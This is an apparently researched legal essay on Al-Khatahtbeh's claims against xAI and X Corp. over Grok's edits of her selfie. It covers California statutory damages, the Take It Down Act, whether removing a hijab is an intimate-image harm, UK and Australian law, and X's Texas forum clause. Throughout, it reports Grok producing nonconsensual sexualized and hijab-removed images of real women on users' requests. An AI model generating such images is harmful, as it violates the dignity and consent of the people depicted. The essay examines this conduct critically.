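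Al-Khatahtbeh's allegation that X hid the images only from her could be useful evidence, because it suggests that X had registered her reports. But X may automatically hide a post from anyone who reports it, in which case hiding the images shows little more than that her reports arrived. The plaintiff in *Doe* says X removed her picture on the third day, after she had reported it several times a day. If so, X could remove such pictures fairly quickly. Al-Khatahtbeh says some of hers were still public on March 20, eleven weeks after she reported them. By then xAI had also received Bonta's letter. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes the letter as a demand for immediate action to stop the creation and distribution of such images, though xAI would not have learned about hers in particular from it.

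### Damages and malice

A plaintiff who wins and was harmed by the violation can seek either compensation for her actual losses, including emotional distress, or statutory damages. The court sets statutory damages within a fixed range, and she doesn't have to prove what her losses were worth. She can choose between the two at any time before final judgment. In either case, she can also seek punitive damages, her legal fees and any money the defendant made from the pictures. The money made from the pictures would be hard to establish here because Grok edited Al-Khatahtbeh's selfie while the feature was still free, about a week before X restricted it to subscribers, who paid from $8 a month according to the *Doe* complaint.

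She is asking for $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 per violation on the ground that the companies acted with malice. If she proved six violations, the court would award between $9,000 and $300,000, or up to $1.5 million if it found malice. Six is a hypothetical number, but it is realistic, since KQED reports that one of the plaintiffs in the class action, identified as Ohio Doe, says Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days.

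The section sets these damages for all of the unauthorized acts "with respect to any one work", not for each violation. This is probably deliberate, because the legislature did write "per violation" further down, for the penalties that public prosecutors can collect. The "one work" wording closely follows the federal Copyright Act, under which a plaintiff gets one award of statutory damages for each work, however many copies the infringer made.

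If courts read section 1708.86 the same way, six different pictures would still count as six works and the totals would not change. But one picture that Grok posted six times would count once, for $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 with malice. The companies might argue that six edits of one selfie are a single altered work, though treating each picture as a separate work is more natural. The section also allows no recovery for a picture outside its definitions. If only two of the six pictures showed nudity, the range would be $3,000 to $100,000, or up to $500,000 with malice.

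Malice can mean an intent to harm the person depicted. The users who had slurs written on Al-Khatahtbeh's forehead may have had that intent, but she is not suing them. Against the companies, she would probably rely on the other definition of malice, "despicable conduct" with a willful and knowing disregard of her rights. Conduct is despicable if it is so vile, base or contemptible that a reasonable person would look down on it and despise it. Knowing disregard means being aware of the probable harmful consequences and deliberately failing to avoid them.

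Malice therefore requires more than carelessness. Somebody at the companies must have seen that harm was likely and decided not to prevent it. Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November, also allege inadequate safeguards. The title of Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) quotes a version of the accusation that describes a choice rather than an oversight. If a court accepted that version, it would come close to malice.

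The plaintiff in *Doe* similarly alleges that on January 8 xAI responded to the outcry by charging for the feature instead of preventing the pictures. xAI can reply that sexualized images on X fell sharply after the change, and that X announced a ban on bikini edits of real people the following week. These were at least attempts to avoid the harm, even if late. They came after Grok had edited Al-Khatahtbeh's selfie, so they matter mainly for the pictures that stayed up. To prove malice on or around January 2, Al-Khatahtbeh would probably need internal messages from before the new year, and she is unlikely to get those unless her claims survive a motion to dismiss.

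### The federal Take It Down Act

Congress enacted the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images, including fakes, and requires platforms to remove them.

The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as a fake intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from a real one. Its definition of an intimate visual depiction comes from a 2022 law and covers uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, the uncovered nipple of a female past puberty, sexual fluids on or from a person's body, and sexually explicit conduct.

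Under the federal definition, much as in California, removing a hijab, adding an ordinary bikini or writing on the face does not make a picture an intimate visual depiction. See-through lingerie is less likely to qualify than in California, because a nipple visible under lace is hardly uncovered. Pictures with white liquid might qualify more easily, since the federal definition covers the display of sexual fluids on a body and does not require ejaculation directly onto the person. A slur on the forehead could help a defendant, because it might lead a viewer to guess that the picture was fake.

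The two laws also differ on consent. The federal law defines it as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" made free from force, fraud or coercion. Unlike California's, it does not require a signed document, so a defendant could more easily claim consent under it.

The act's criminal provision covers publishing images, not making them. Many of Grok's pictures were not intimate enough to qualify, and in January the duty to remove images had not yet taken effect. Representative Maria Salazar, who helped write the act, therefore overstated its reach that month when she called it "crystal clear" that making, sharing or leaving up images like Grok's was illegal. The act also gives victims no right to sue. Hendrix reported in January that the Senate had unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue in federal court over sexually explicit fakes of themselves.

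Under the removal duty, a platform must provide a way for people to report an intimate image published without their consent, and it must take the image down within 48 hours of receiving notice. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* explains that platforms had up to a year to build their systems. The duty therefore began on May 19, 2026.

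Al-Khatahtbeh reported her images four and a half months before that, when the act did not yet require X to remove anything within 48 hours. If any were still up in late May, she could have sent a new notice to trigger the 48-hour deadline, but only for pictures that met the federal definition. X could have left up a picture of her in a bikini, or one without her hijab, and still complied. Her allegation that xAI had no process for removing reported images within 48 hours is therefore more useful to her negligence claims, where she can argue that a reasonably careful company would have had one before the law required it.

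## Whether a picture without the hijab is an intimate image

California's definitions are based on body parts and sexual acts, so they do not cover a picture in which Grok's only change was to remove Al-Khatahtbeh's hijab. But people also use "intimate" for what they show to a spouse or family and keep from everyone else. If a woman always wears a hijab in public, her hair is intimate in this sense, even though strangers see other women's hair every day.

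Both ways of defining an intimate image have drawbacks. A list of body parts is the same for everyone, and anyone who shares a picture can usually tell from the picture whether the list applies. However, it doesn't protect people whose sense of exposure differs from the majority's. A law based on what a person keeps covered would protect them, but nobody can tell from a picture of a bareheaded woman whether she normally covers her hair.

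Which line is better depends partly on what the law is meant to protect. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a report by the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, says that taking or sharing intimate images without consent violates a person's "sexual autonomy, bodily privacy and dignity". Removing only a hijab can certainly violate dignity. It also affects sexual autonomy if users or viewers treat the result as sexual, which some do. It is harder to say whether it violates bodily privacy, because Grok invented the hair and the picture doesn't show the woman's own.

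### Australia's rule on religious dress

Australian law protects some images of this kind. Under the Australian Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021), which took effect in January 2022, a picture can be intimate because it shows private parts, because it shows a private activity such as showering, or because it shows someone without religious or cultural dress. The rule on dress has three conditions:

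1. Because of a religious or cultural background, the person "consistently wears" particular attire whenever in public.
2. The picture shows the person without that attire, or appears to.
3. It does so in "circumstances" where "an ordinary reasonable person" would expect privacy.

Under the Act, it doesn't matter whether anyone has altered the picture. Consent has to be express, voluntary and informed. Anyone who posts an intimate image without consent may have to pay a civil penalty, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can order a platform to take it down.

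Australian law does not govern Al-Khatahtbeh's claims, but her selfie is a good test of the rule. An edit that removes the scarf easily meets the second condition. The first condition might exclude a woman who covers her hair on most days but not all, because of the words "consistently" and "whenever".

The condition on expected privacy is the main obstacle, because Al-Khatahtbeh took the selfie at a mayor's inauguration. If "circumstances" means where she took the photograph, the edit does not meet the condition, and almost no edit of a photograph from a public place would. The words "appears to depict" and the provision on altered material would then have little effect.

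The word could instead mean the circumstances that the picture shows. A picture of her bareheaded at the inauguration would then not qualify, but one in which Grok had also moved her to a bedroom would. That result is odd, since most viewers would recognize her equally well in both, but this is probably the most natural reading of the text.

Al-Khatahtbeh's best argument under such a law would be that being without the scarf is itself one of the circumstances. This works well for lingerie, because an ordinary person in underwear would expect privacy whatever the background, but less well for hair. Most people do not expect privacy when they are bareheaded, so a court would have to imagine an ordinary person who always wears a hijab. In the Act's definition of abusive material aimed at adults, Parliament wrote "an ordinary reasonable person in the position of" the adult concerned, but it left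 those words out here. Also, if a missing scarf always creates an expectation of privacy, the third condition adds nothing to the second.

So even the Australian rule probably doesn't cover a plain hijab removal from a photograph of a public event. It seems to fit much better when someone posts a real photograph of a woman at home without her hijab. In September 2025 the Federal Court applied the Act's ban on posting intimate images, but The Spectator Australia describes the material in that case as showing sexual acts, so the judgment doesn't settle how the condition works for religious dress.

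### The British debate on "culturally intimate" images

In 2021 the Law Commission asked the public whether the criminal law should cover images that particular religious groups consider intimate, if the perpetrator knows that the person depicted does too. Several women's organizations said it should. Muslim Women's Network UK's *Written Evidence to the Law Commission* (2021) argued for a broad definition and said that the issue was more often cultural than purely religious. End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Intimate Image Abuse Consultation response* (2021) called for a right to "intimate privacy", meaning control over the boundaries of one's intimate life, and said the law should cover more than religious attire. A briefing by Clare McGlynn, a law professor who studies image-based sexual abuse, proposed covering pictures of women without their "chosen or expected" religious or cultural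 dress.

The main worry was that the law might punish people who did not know that a picture was intimate. Muslim Women's Network UK proposed asking whether a reasonable person with the perpetrator's knowledge would have thought the picture intimate. Its helpline staff generally found that perpetrators shared the victim's background or at least understood it.

This worry mostly disappears when someone edits a photograph. A person who forwards a real picture of a bareheaded woman may not know that she ever covers her hair. But a user who asks Grok to remove a hijab has seen her wearing it. The prompt is close to proof that the user knew she covers her hair, though the user might not know how much the scarf matters to her. Knowledge is therefore easier to prove with an edited photograph than with a leaked one, but a breach of privacy is harder to prove.

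The offense that the UK Parliament eventually created in the *Online Safety Act 2023* does not mention religious dress. The Act makes it a crime to share a picture that "shows, or appears to show" another person "in an intimate state" without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Islam Channel's *Owning non-consensual images of Muslim women without hijabs should be criminal offence* summarizes the intimate states as sexual acts, partial nudity and using the toilet.

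Campaigners tried again in early 2024, when Jess Phillips, a Labour MP who later became the minister for policy on violence against women, proposed an amendment to a criminal justice bill. The amendment would have covered images of a person without "modesty clothing such as a hijab or niqab" (a face veil) if the person normally wears it, according to Changing Lives' *Tackling intimate image abuse through policy and practice*. The bill lapsed when the government called a general election that summer.

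In March 2025 the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee said that abuse could include "culturally intimate" material, such as a picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab. It recommended a definition very like Australia's. The definition would have required only that the person "commonly wears" the attire, which would help a woman who sometimes goes without it.

The committee also wanted to make possessing nonconsensual intimate images a crime, on the same legal footing as possessing child sexual abuse material, as SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) explains. Press coverage combined this recommendation with the one to widen the definition. Arab News ran the headline *Non-consensual possession of images of Muslim women without hijabs could become offense*, and GB News said the committee wanted to treat pictures of women without headscarves as harshly as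 child abuse images. These reports fairly described the combined effect of the two proposals, but they made the wider definition sound more extreme than it was, because Parliament could have widened it for sharing offenses without changing the law on possession.

On May 20, 2025, the government rejected 14 of the committee's 19 recommendations in whole or in part, including the possession offense, according to *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse*, a response from the online safety charity SWGfL. The government said it would be hard to establish whether someone possessed an image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. This would be harder for pictures without a hijab, because a prosecutor would also have to prove what the woman usually wore.

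The Women and Equalities Committee wrote back two weeks later. In its letter, *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), the committee pressed the government on removing images and on time limits for prosecution, but did not mention religious dress. The idea had some support in Parliament, but does not seem to have been a priority even for the committee that proposed it.

### New York's settlement over police photographs

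The closest comparison in the United States is a class action by people whom New York City police had forced to remove religious head coverings for arrest photographs, which showed their real hair. The city settled the case for $17.5 million in April 2024. The lead plaintiffs, Jamilla Clark and Arwa Aziz, were Muslim women whom police had arrested in 2017 for allegedly violating protective orders.

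According to Justia, Clark said officers threatened to prosecute her if she kept her hijab on, and Aziz said they photographed her without hers for nearly five minutes. MuslimGirl, the website that Al-Khatahtbeh founded, reported in *Here Is Why NYPD Succumbed To Pay $17.5M to These Muslim Women* that male prisoners and police officers were present when Aziz was photographed. The women's lawyers compared the removal to a strip search. "I felt as if I were naked," Clark said in a statement published by Insurance Journal (2024).

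Eligible people could receive between $7,824 and $13,125 for each time police removed a covering, depending on how many signed up, according to JURIST's *New York City to pay $17.5M settlement to Muslim arrestees* (2024). Legal Reader reported that about $13.1 million would go to a class of an estimated 3,600 men and women. If all of them had claimed once, each would have received about $3,600. The published range therefore implies between about 1,000 and 1,700 claims. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it, the Pluralism Project noted.

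The settlement helps Al-Khatahtbeh in one respect, because it shows that a large American city was willing to pay substantial sums over the loss of a hijab with no nudity involved, and that the photograph was a central part of the complaint. If a jury ever has to set damages for her distress over the scarf, her lawyers might mention these amounts, though a settlement is a compromise and doesn't bind any other court.

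Clark and Aziz's case differs from Al-Khatahtbeh's in several ways. They relied on the First Amendment, the New York constitution and a federal law on the religious rights of people in custody, all of which restrict governments, but xAI and X are private companies. The police also had physical power over the women, who had to take off their scarves and stand there while men saw their hair. Nobody touched Al-Khatahtbeh or saw her real hair.

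### Why removing the hijab might be a wrong in itself

That last difference raises a moral question which the statutes do not answer. Suppose Grok had removed the scarf and left the fur coat alone. The result would be a picture of a woman in ordinary clothes. To say that it wrongs her, without relying on lingerie or slurs, one could argue as follows:

1. Al-Khatahtbeh has the right to decide who sees her hair.
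2. The edited picture presents her with her hair uncovered.
3. Its audience treats it as a picture of her.
4. Presenting her this way to an audience overrides her decision.
5. So making and posting the picture wrongs her, even if nothing in it is sexual.

Few people would dispute that she has some right of this kind. Pulling off a stranger's scarf in the street is an assault. Her reason for wearing it, whether religious duty, public statement or habit, does not matter much, because the right is to decide for herself. The right has limits. If the wind blows her scarf back, a passer-by who notices has done nothing wrong.

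The second and third steps don't depend on anyone being fooled. The edits appeared under the original selfie, where anyone could see the scarf and read the prompt. But a picture can present someone in a certain way without claiming that the scene took place, as a cartoon does. The audience can also treat a known fake as a picture of her. They laugh at it or enjoy it because she is the person in it, and a picture of an invented woman would not have the same appeal. Someone who later comes across a copy without the thread may believe it is real, which makes things worse.

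The main difficulty is the fourth step. Grok made up the hair, so people who saw the picture learned nothing about her real hair. If she decided that strangers should not see it, they still have not, and one could say that the edit left her decision intact.

This objection is right that the edited picture doesn't reveal the woman's real hair. But software also invents the body in a fake nude, and California and Congress both legislated against such pictures anyway. Anyone who thinks a realistic fake nude wrongs the person in it already accepts that a picture can wrong someone without revealing anything, so they would need some other reason to treat hair differently.

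One possible reason is that nearly everyone understands what it means to show a stranger naked, while the significance of a hijab varies from person to person. I think this affects how much we can blame a user who did not understand the hijab's significance and how clearly a legislature can define an offense, but it does not show that the woman has suffered no wrong.

Philosophers who write about deepfakes have mostly looked beyond secrecy to explain what is wrong with them. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues that the most distinctive wrong is using people's image or voice to portray them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. On this view the fourth step is sound, because Al-Khatahtbeh's decision to wear a hijab was partly a decision about how to appear to other people, and the edit overrode it.

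In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Regina Rini and Leah Cohen (2022) describe another wrong, in which a fake forces its subject to deny or correct it. A woman in Al-Khatahtbeh's position can either leave the picture unanswered or tell the public that the hair is not hers, but a denial draws more attention to what she wanted to keep out of view.

De Ruiter's account may cover too much for a law on intimate images. A man who never drinks might hate a fake picture of himself holding whisky, and the picture could wrong him, but few people would call it intimate. The hijab differs because it governs who may see part of Al-Khatahtbeh's body. So the case for calling the edit intimate has to show both that it portrays her as she would refuse to be portrayed and that it does so by appearing to expose something she keeps covered.

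Treating bare hair like nudity might also imply that women who show their hair are immodest. The argument above avoids this implication because it depends on each woman's own decision. McGlynn's phrase "chosen or expected" does not entirely avoid it, because a family may expect a woman to wear a scarf when she has chosen not to.

### What Muslim women have said about the harm

Clark compared losing her hijab to being naked, which fits the idea that hair can be intimate. Al-Khatahtbeh compared the edit to someone ripping the scarf off her, which emphasizes force more.

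Muslim Women's Network UK says in its evidence that a victim may not consider a picture intimate herself, but may know that her family or community would. In one case it describes, a bridesmaid photographed a woman in a bra and petticoat while she was changing clothes at a wedding. Someone later used the picture to suggest that the bridesmaid's brother had seen the woman nude. Under pressure, she ended her engagement and was forced to marry the brother. The organization also says that even pictures of people holding hands can put some Muslim women at risk.

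In cases like these, the danger comes from what other people will do when they see the picture. A fake can be as dangerous as a real photograph if the woman's relatives believe it, and an argument based on her own decision about her hair leaves out much of this danger. Al-Khatahtbeh's reported allegations do not mention any such danger. A law written for the women who call the helpline would therefore be based on a picture's likely consequences, but her case calls for one based on consent.

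bdnews24.com's *AI disrobing hijabs* (2026) reports a view closer to Al-Khatahtbeh's from Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group. Leidig says that removing a hijab can violate privacy, dignity and religious boundaries without exposing the body.

### Harder cases

The argument is much weaker if the user who removes a woman's hijab in Grok's app is the only person who ever sees the picture. In *Introducing the pervert's dilemma*, Carl Öhman (2020) asks why making a deepfake for private use should be worse than having a sexual fantasy, which most people do not condemn. Öhman answers that the difference appears only when one considers the role of deepfakes in the degradation of women generally. One could say something similar about hijab removal and hostility toward Muslims, but this would make it a wrong to a group more than to the woman in the picture.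 Unlike a fantasy, a private file can also leak.

Grok's users also added hijabs to pictures of women who do not wear them. Tenbarge describes an earlier account, DignifAI, that gained more than 50,000 followers in 2024 by editing women's pictures to add clothes and remove tattoos. Adding a hijab overrides a woman's decision about how to appear, just as removing one does. It might be even more upsetting for a woman who gave up the hijab despite threats from her family. But adding one does not appear to expose anything, so "intimate image" is the wrong term.

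Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, told Tenbarge that such edits are a way of controlling women's likenesses. Control explains edits in both directions, while intimacy explains only one. If control is the wrong, a broader law on unwanted fakes would address it better than expanding the list of what counts as intimate.

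Every step of the argument also applies to a Sikh man's turban, because many Sikhs keep their hair uncut and covered in public as a matter of faith. Hardly anyone, though, would see a picture of a Sikh man without his turban as sexual. Australia's rule applies to both men and women, and the New York class included men. Phillips's amendment might not have covered a turban, because its wording was "modesty clothing".

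A nun's habit is a less clear case, because some habits cover the hair and some do not, and a nun may wear one mainly as a sign of her vows. An edit that puts her in a party dress misrepresents her way of life, but whether it exposes anything depends on the dress and on what the habit was for. The Australian rule would treat her habit as religious attire either way, and would treat a priest's collar the same if he always wore it in public. This helps explain why Parliament added a condition about privacy, since without it a snapshot of a priest in a T-shirt could count as an intimate image.

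Finally, a woman may have stopped wearing the scarf. If a user removes the hijab from an old photograph of her, the edit shows her roughly as she now appears every day. She might still object to strangers altering her old photographs, but the edit no longer overrides her decision about who sees her hair. The Australian Act uses the present tense, "wears", which suggests that it would not treat this edit as an intimate image. The case is harder for a woman who has recently begun to cover her hair and has years of real, public photographs without a scarf. Sharing those photographs reveals how her hair looked, but it seems less objectionable than sharing a fake, because she chose to appear that way at the time.

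### Jess Asato's privacy claim in England

Asato, the British MP who is suing xAI in London, relies on a legal theory that does not require an intimate image. After she criticized Grok's sexualized pictures in early January 2026, users began asking it for pictures of her. Some showed her in a bikini. Others showed her with a swastika, or pregnant with quintuplets in a kitchen, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). She also describes a video with no nudity, made from a television interview, in which men surround her, drug her with chloroform and lift her skirt. "It's the lack of consent," she said of the material as a whole.

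Her comparison with physical stripping is more cautious than Al-Khatahtbeh's. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) reported her saying that nobody could walk up to her in the street and put her in a bikini, and that the feeling online, "while it is not quite the same, is very similar".

JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) sets out Asato's two kinds of claim, one of which is misuse of private information. For this claim, an English court asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy and, if so, whether the other side's freedom of expression outweighs it. xAI could argue that an invented picture contains no private information. The Court of Appeal partly answered that argument in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a case about a book by a singer's former friend, when it held that the test is whether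 information is private, not whether it is true. But that book drew on a real friendship and real confidences, so Asato needs the court to go further and protect her from an entirely invented scene.

Asato's other claim is under data protection law, where it matters less that the pictures are false, because personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person, even if it is inaccurate. She relies on several articles of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. They require a company to handle personal data fairly and accurately, have a lawful basis for using it, take special care with sensitive data, respect a person's objection and design its systems with these duties in mind.

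A woman in England whose hijab Grok had removed could try the same route, and she would not have to persuade a court that hair is intimate. Her photograph would arguably reveal her religion, which counts as sensitive data, though xAI could reply that she had made her religion public by posting the photograph.

Asato wants damages and an order that xAI delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from generating images of her or training on her data. The court had not granted such an order by late October. The order would cover any image Grok generates of her, whether it shows her in a bikini or with a different hairstyle.

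## What posting a photograph on X permits

Al-Khatahtbeh posted her selfie publicly on X. The companies could argue that a public post invites edits, but that argument is weak. A stronger argument would be that X's terms of service require her to sue in Texas.

By posting the selfie, Al-Khatahtbeh consented to being seen in it. Consenting to being altered would mean agreeing that strangers could change her appearance and publish the result. Accepting a company's terms means agreeing to a contract, which most people click through without reading. Someone can give one of these kinds of consent without the others. An actor can pose for a publicity photograph under a contract that forbids retouching, and a woman can let a friend post her picture on X without ever opening an account there.

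### Whether a public post invites edits

Unlike looking at the selfie, editing it replaces Al-Khatahtbeh's choice about how to appear with the editor's own. She could have taken off her scarf at the inauguration if she had been willing to show her hair in public, so the photograph is fairly good evidence that she did not agree to the edit.

The best argument on the other side is based on custom. X users crop, caption and make fun of one another's pictures all the time, and Grok had been editing pictures on request for months. Anyone who posts there presumably knows this and might be said to accept it implicitly, as a football player accepts being tackled. The law recognizes implied consent of this kind.

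But a custom covers only what the people taking part generally accept. A woman who accepts that others may caption her photograph has not agreed to be shown in lingerie, just as a player who accepts tackles has not agreed to be punched in the face. The "Edit image" button was only about a week old when Al-Khatahtbeh posted, too new for a custom to have settled around it. Users had been asking Grok to undress women for longer than that, but a person can know about a practice without agreeing to it. Her silence is also weak evidence of agreement, because X gave people no way to opt out.

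Free speech law may protect some edits of public figures made without anyone's permission, as it protects political cartoons. That defense does not depend on what Al-Khatahtbeh consented to.

### The license over posted photographs

According to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors websites' terms, X users give the company a worldwide, royalty-free license to use, reproduce, adapt and distribute whatever they post, including for training generative AI. These terms took effect after Al-Khatahtbeh posted, but the earlier ones were probably similar, because social networks have had broad licenses for years.

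A license like this is mainly about copyright, though the companies might point to the word "adapt" in it. Al-Khatahtbeh took the selfie, so she presumably owns the copyright, and X needs her permission to copy the file or crop it for a preview. She is not suing over copyright, and permission to adapt a photograph does not settle what a company may do with the likeness of the person in it. If a friend had taken and posted the picture, the friend would have granted X the same license, but nobody would think that the friend could agree on Al-Khatahtbeh's behalf to a picture of her in lingerie.

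The license does not help the companies under section 1708.86, which requires a signed agreement describing the material. They could still cite it against the negligence and distress claims as evidence that Al-Khatahtbeh accepted some changes to her photograph, but a judge would probably take "adapt" in the license to mean changes like resizing.

### The clause sending lawsuits to Texas

Until November 2024, X's terms required users to sue it in California, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) explains. New terms that took effect on November 15 required them to sue in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas or the state courts of Tarrant County, according to ABA Journal's *Your lawsuit against X is required to be filed in Texas*. X had just moved its headquarters to Bastrop, Texas, which is in the Western District, not the Northern.

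Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of courts was "a form of judge shopping". Reed O'Connor, one of the Northern District's few judges in Fort Worth, has presided over two Musk-related suits and reported Tesla stock in his 2023 financial disclosure. X did not answer when KQED asked why it chose those courts.

The November 2024 terms were still in force when Grok edited the selfie. X had publicized them with a month-long banner on its terms pages and a prompt in the app, according to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated December 16, announced another version for January 15, 2026. It described one change as clarifying that X's choice of law and courts applied to "both current and future lawsuits". By May, the clause specified federal and state courts in Wichita or Tarrant County,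 according to ConductAtlas' *Exclusive Forum in Texas Courts for US Users* (2026). In the version ConductAtlas summarizes, if a court refuses to enforce the Texas clause, the dispute goes to binding arbitration, a private hearing, before a retired federal judge in Tarrant County.

A clause like this decides only where a case is heard. But X's terms also choose Texas law, and a judge who applied it to Al-Khatahtbeh's whole case could dismiss her claim under the California statute, her only claim with fixed damages. Her lawyers would argue that an agreement about using a website does not govern a claim over fake sexual pictures.

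It is harder to say whether a Texas judge would be less sympathetic than a California one. In *Doe v. X Corp.*, a creator on the subscription site OnlyFans sued X after someone shared his photographs on X, and a California judge sent the case to Texas. Judge O'Connor dismissed it in February 2026 because the images had not been "produced" by fraud or misrepresentation, according to Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al*. A California judge might well have read the statute the same way.

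### The dispute in *Doe v. X.AI*

Judge P. Casey Pitts of the federal court in San José has already had to deal with the Texas clause in *Doe v. X.AI* (5:26-cv-00772), the class action over Grok's images. The law firm Berger Montague filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on January 23 for a single plaintiff, and three more joined later. The complaint named only xAI companies as defendants, but xAI still relied on X's terms when it asked Pitts to transfer the case to Texas.

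Three of the four plaintiffs use X. According to KQED, xAI said that each of them had twice clicked a "Got it" button on a notice about updated terms and had kept using X through June, which counts as consent under the terms. The company also said that three judges in the same district had already enforced the Texas clause.

The plaintiffs replied that xAI had not shown that they agreed to the terms, some of which X had revised during the lawsuit. They said xAI had produced no screenshot of either of X's sign-up screens and had never specified which screen each plaintiff saw. One plaintiff, identified as New Jersey Doe, opened his account in March 2009, when the terms did not yet bind users to future revisions.

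The age of his account is a good argument against the claim that he agreed in advance to whatever terms came later. It is weaker against the "Got it" clicks, which xAI could present as new agreements. Whether they count as agreements depends largely on the wording around the button, because "Got it" ordinarily means "I understand", and a person can understand a change without agreeing to it.

Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms and that the details of the interface "matter a ton". In his blog post *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, he calls a clause that lets a company change its terms without notifying users "toxic" to the whole agreement. He was writing about a rent-payment site where tenants accepted new terms just by visiting. X did notify users, so its updates are easier to defend.

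The fourth plaintiff, South Carolina Roe, does not appear to use X. She alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor, and nobody shared those pictures on X. X's terms therefore seem unlikely to bind her. Police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. xAI also asked Pitts to pause the lawsuit during related criminal proceedings, presumably those against her father.

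On July 30 Pitts denied xAI's request to overturn an earlier order letting the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. He found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Al-Khatahtbeh is suing under her own name, so this dispute should not come up in her case.

Pitts refused on September 28 to transfer or pause the case. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* gives the result but not his reasons, which matter for Al-Khatahtbeh. If he decided that clicking "Got it" was not agreement, her lawyers can make the same argument. If he mainly wanted to avoid splitting Roe's claims from the others, the ruling helps her much less, because she is the only plaintiff in her case. Either way, the ruling does not bind another judge.

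### How other judges have ruled

Courts in California generally hold people to website terms they have not read only if the site gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" and the user did something that clearly showed agreement. Judges have mostly enforced X's terms and refused to enforce xAI's, as this selection of rulings shows. Most of the details come from PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| Case | Date | Whose terms | Result | Circumstances |
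|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eliza Labs v. X Corp.* | Oct 2025 | X | Enforced | The plaintiff conceded seeing the terms |
| *Doe v. X Corp.* | Nov 2025 | X | Enforced | Blue links between the buttons, a month-long banner, press coverage |
| *Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp.* | Nov 2025 | X | Enforced | Blue links between the buttons; the plaintiff had no lawyer |
| *Trupia v. X Corp.* | Feb 2026 | X | Enforced | The plaintiff conceded that the clause existed and did not oppose the transfer |
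| *Skaggs v. X.AI* | Aug 2026 | xAI | Not enforced | Gray notice at the bottom of the page |
| *Doe v. X.AI* | Sept 2026 | X | Case remained in California | Reasons not reported |
| *Rose v. X.AI* | Oct 2026 | xAI | Not enforced | Same sign-up page as in *Skaggs*; xAI wanted arbitration |

X's record is weaker than it looks, because two of these plaintiffs made concessions and a third had no lawyer. In his post *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld* (2025), Goldman called the sign-up process in *Taddeo-Waite* "vulnerable to challenge in a more contested case". Judge Noël Wise, who ordered the transfer in *Trupia*, also ruled against xAI in *Rose*. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), Wise found that a user who had picked one of the four sign-up buttons had no reason to read the notice at the bottom.

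### What this could mean for Al-Khatahtbeh

No court is known to have considered the terms in Al-Khatahtbeh's case, so what follows is analysis.

The Texas clause is a serious obstacle to keeping her claims against X Corp. in California. She had an X account, and the terms in force in early January required lawsuits to be filed in Texas. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026), Wise quoted the Supreme Court's view that such clauses should control "except in unusual cases". But if Al-Khatahtbeh opened her account before November 2024, X Corp. would need records of what she saw and clicked to show that she accepted the change to Texas courts.

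Al-Khatahtbeh knew which images were still up in March. If she checked by logging in to X, the company could argue that she accepted the January terms by continuing to use the site. It seems unfair to treat checking on the harm as agreement to new terms about suing over it, and a judge might refuse to do so. X would have a stronger argument if she also clicked "Got it" while logged in.

Her lawyers could also argue that the clause does not cover this dispute, because she would have the same complaint if a friend had posted the selfie. Ashley St. Clair made a similar argument in New York, where a judge ordered her case moved to Texas and then refused to halt the transfer, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). Al-Khatahtbeh did post the selfie from her own account, which makes it easier to argue that the dispute is about her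 use of X.

The xAI companies are in a weaker position if they rely on their own terms. Al-Khatahtbeh says she never accepted those terms, and judges have refused to enforce them even against people who signed up for Grok. Her report of the images to Grok may complicate this, because the chat screen on Grok's website carries the notice "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy." She would not have seen the notice if she complained in a reply on X, and if she used the website, she could cite *Skaggs*, in which the judge also found that notice too inconspicuous.

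xAI would probably do better to rely on X's clause, as it did in *Doe v. X.AI*. Courts sometimes let a company use an affiliate's clause if the company is closely involved in what the contract covers. Al-Khatahtbeh's own allegations could help xAI here, because she says X Corp. built Grok into X as a feature of its product. The more closely she ties the companies together to make X Corp. responsible, the easier it is for xAI to say that X's terms protect it too.

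A judge could also send only the claims against X Corp. to Texas, which would leave two courts examining the same pictures. Al-Khatahtbeh could avoid the split by dropping X Corp. from the case, but she would give up her claims against the company that ran the site where the pictures stayed up. Even then, xAI might still invoke X's terms.

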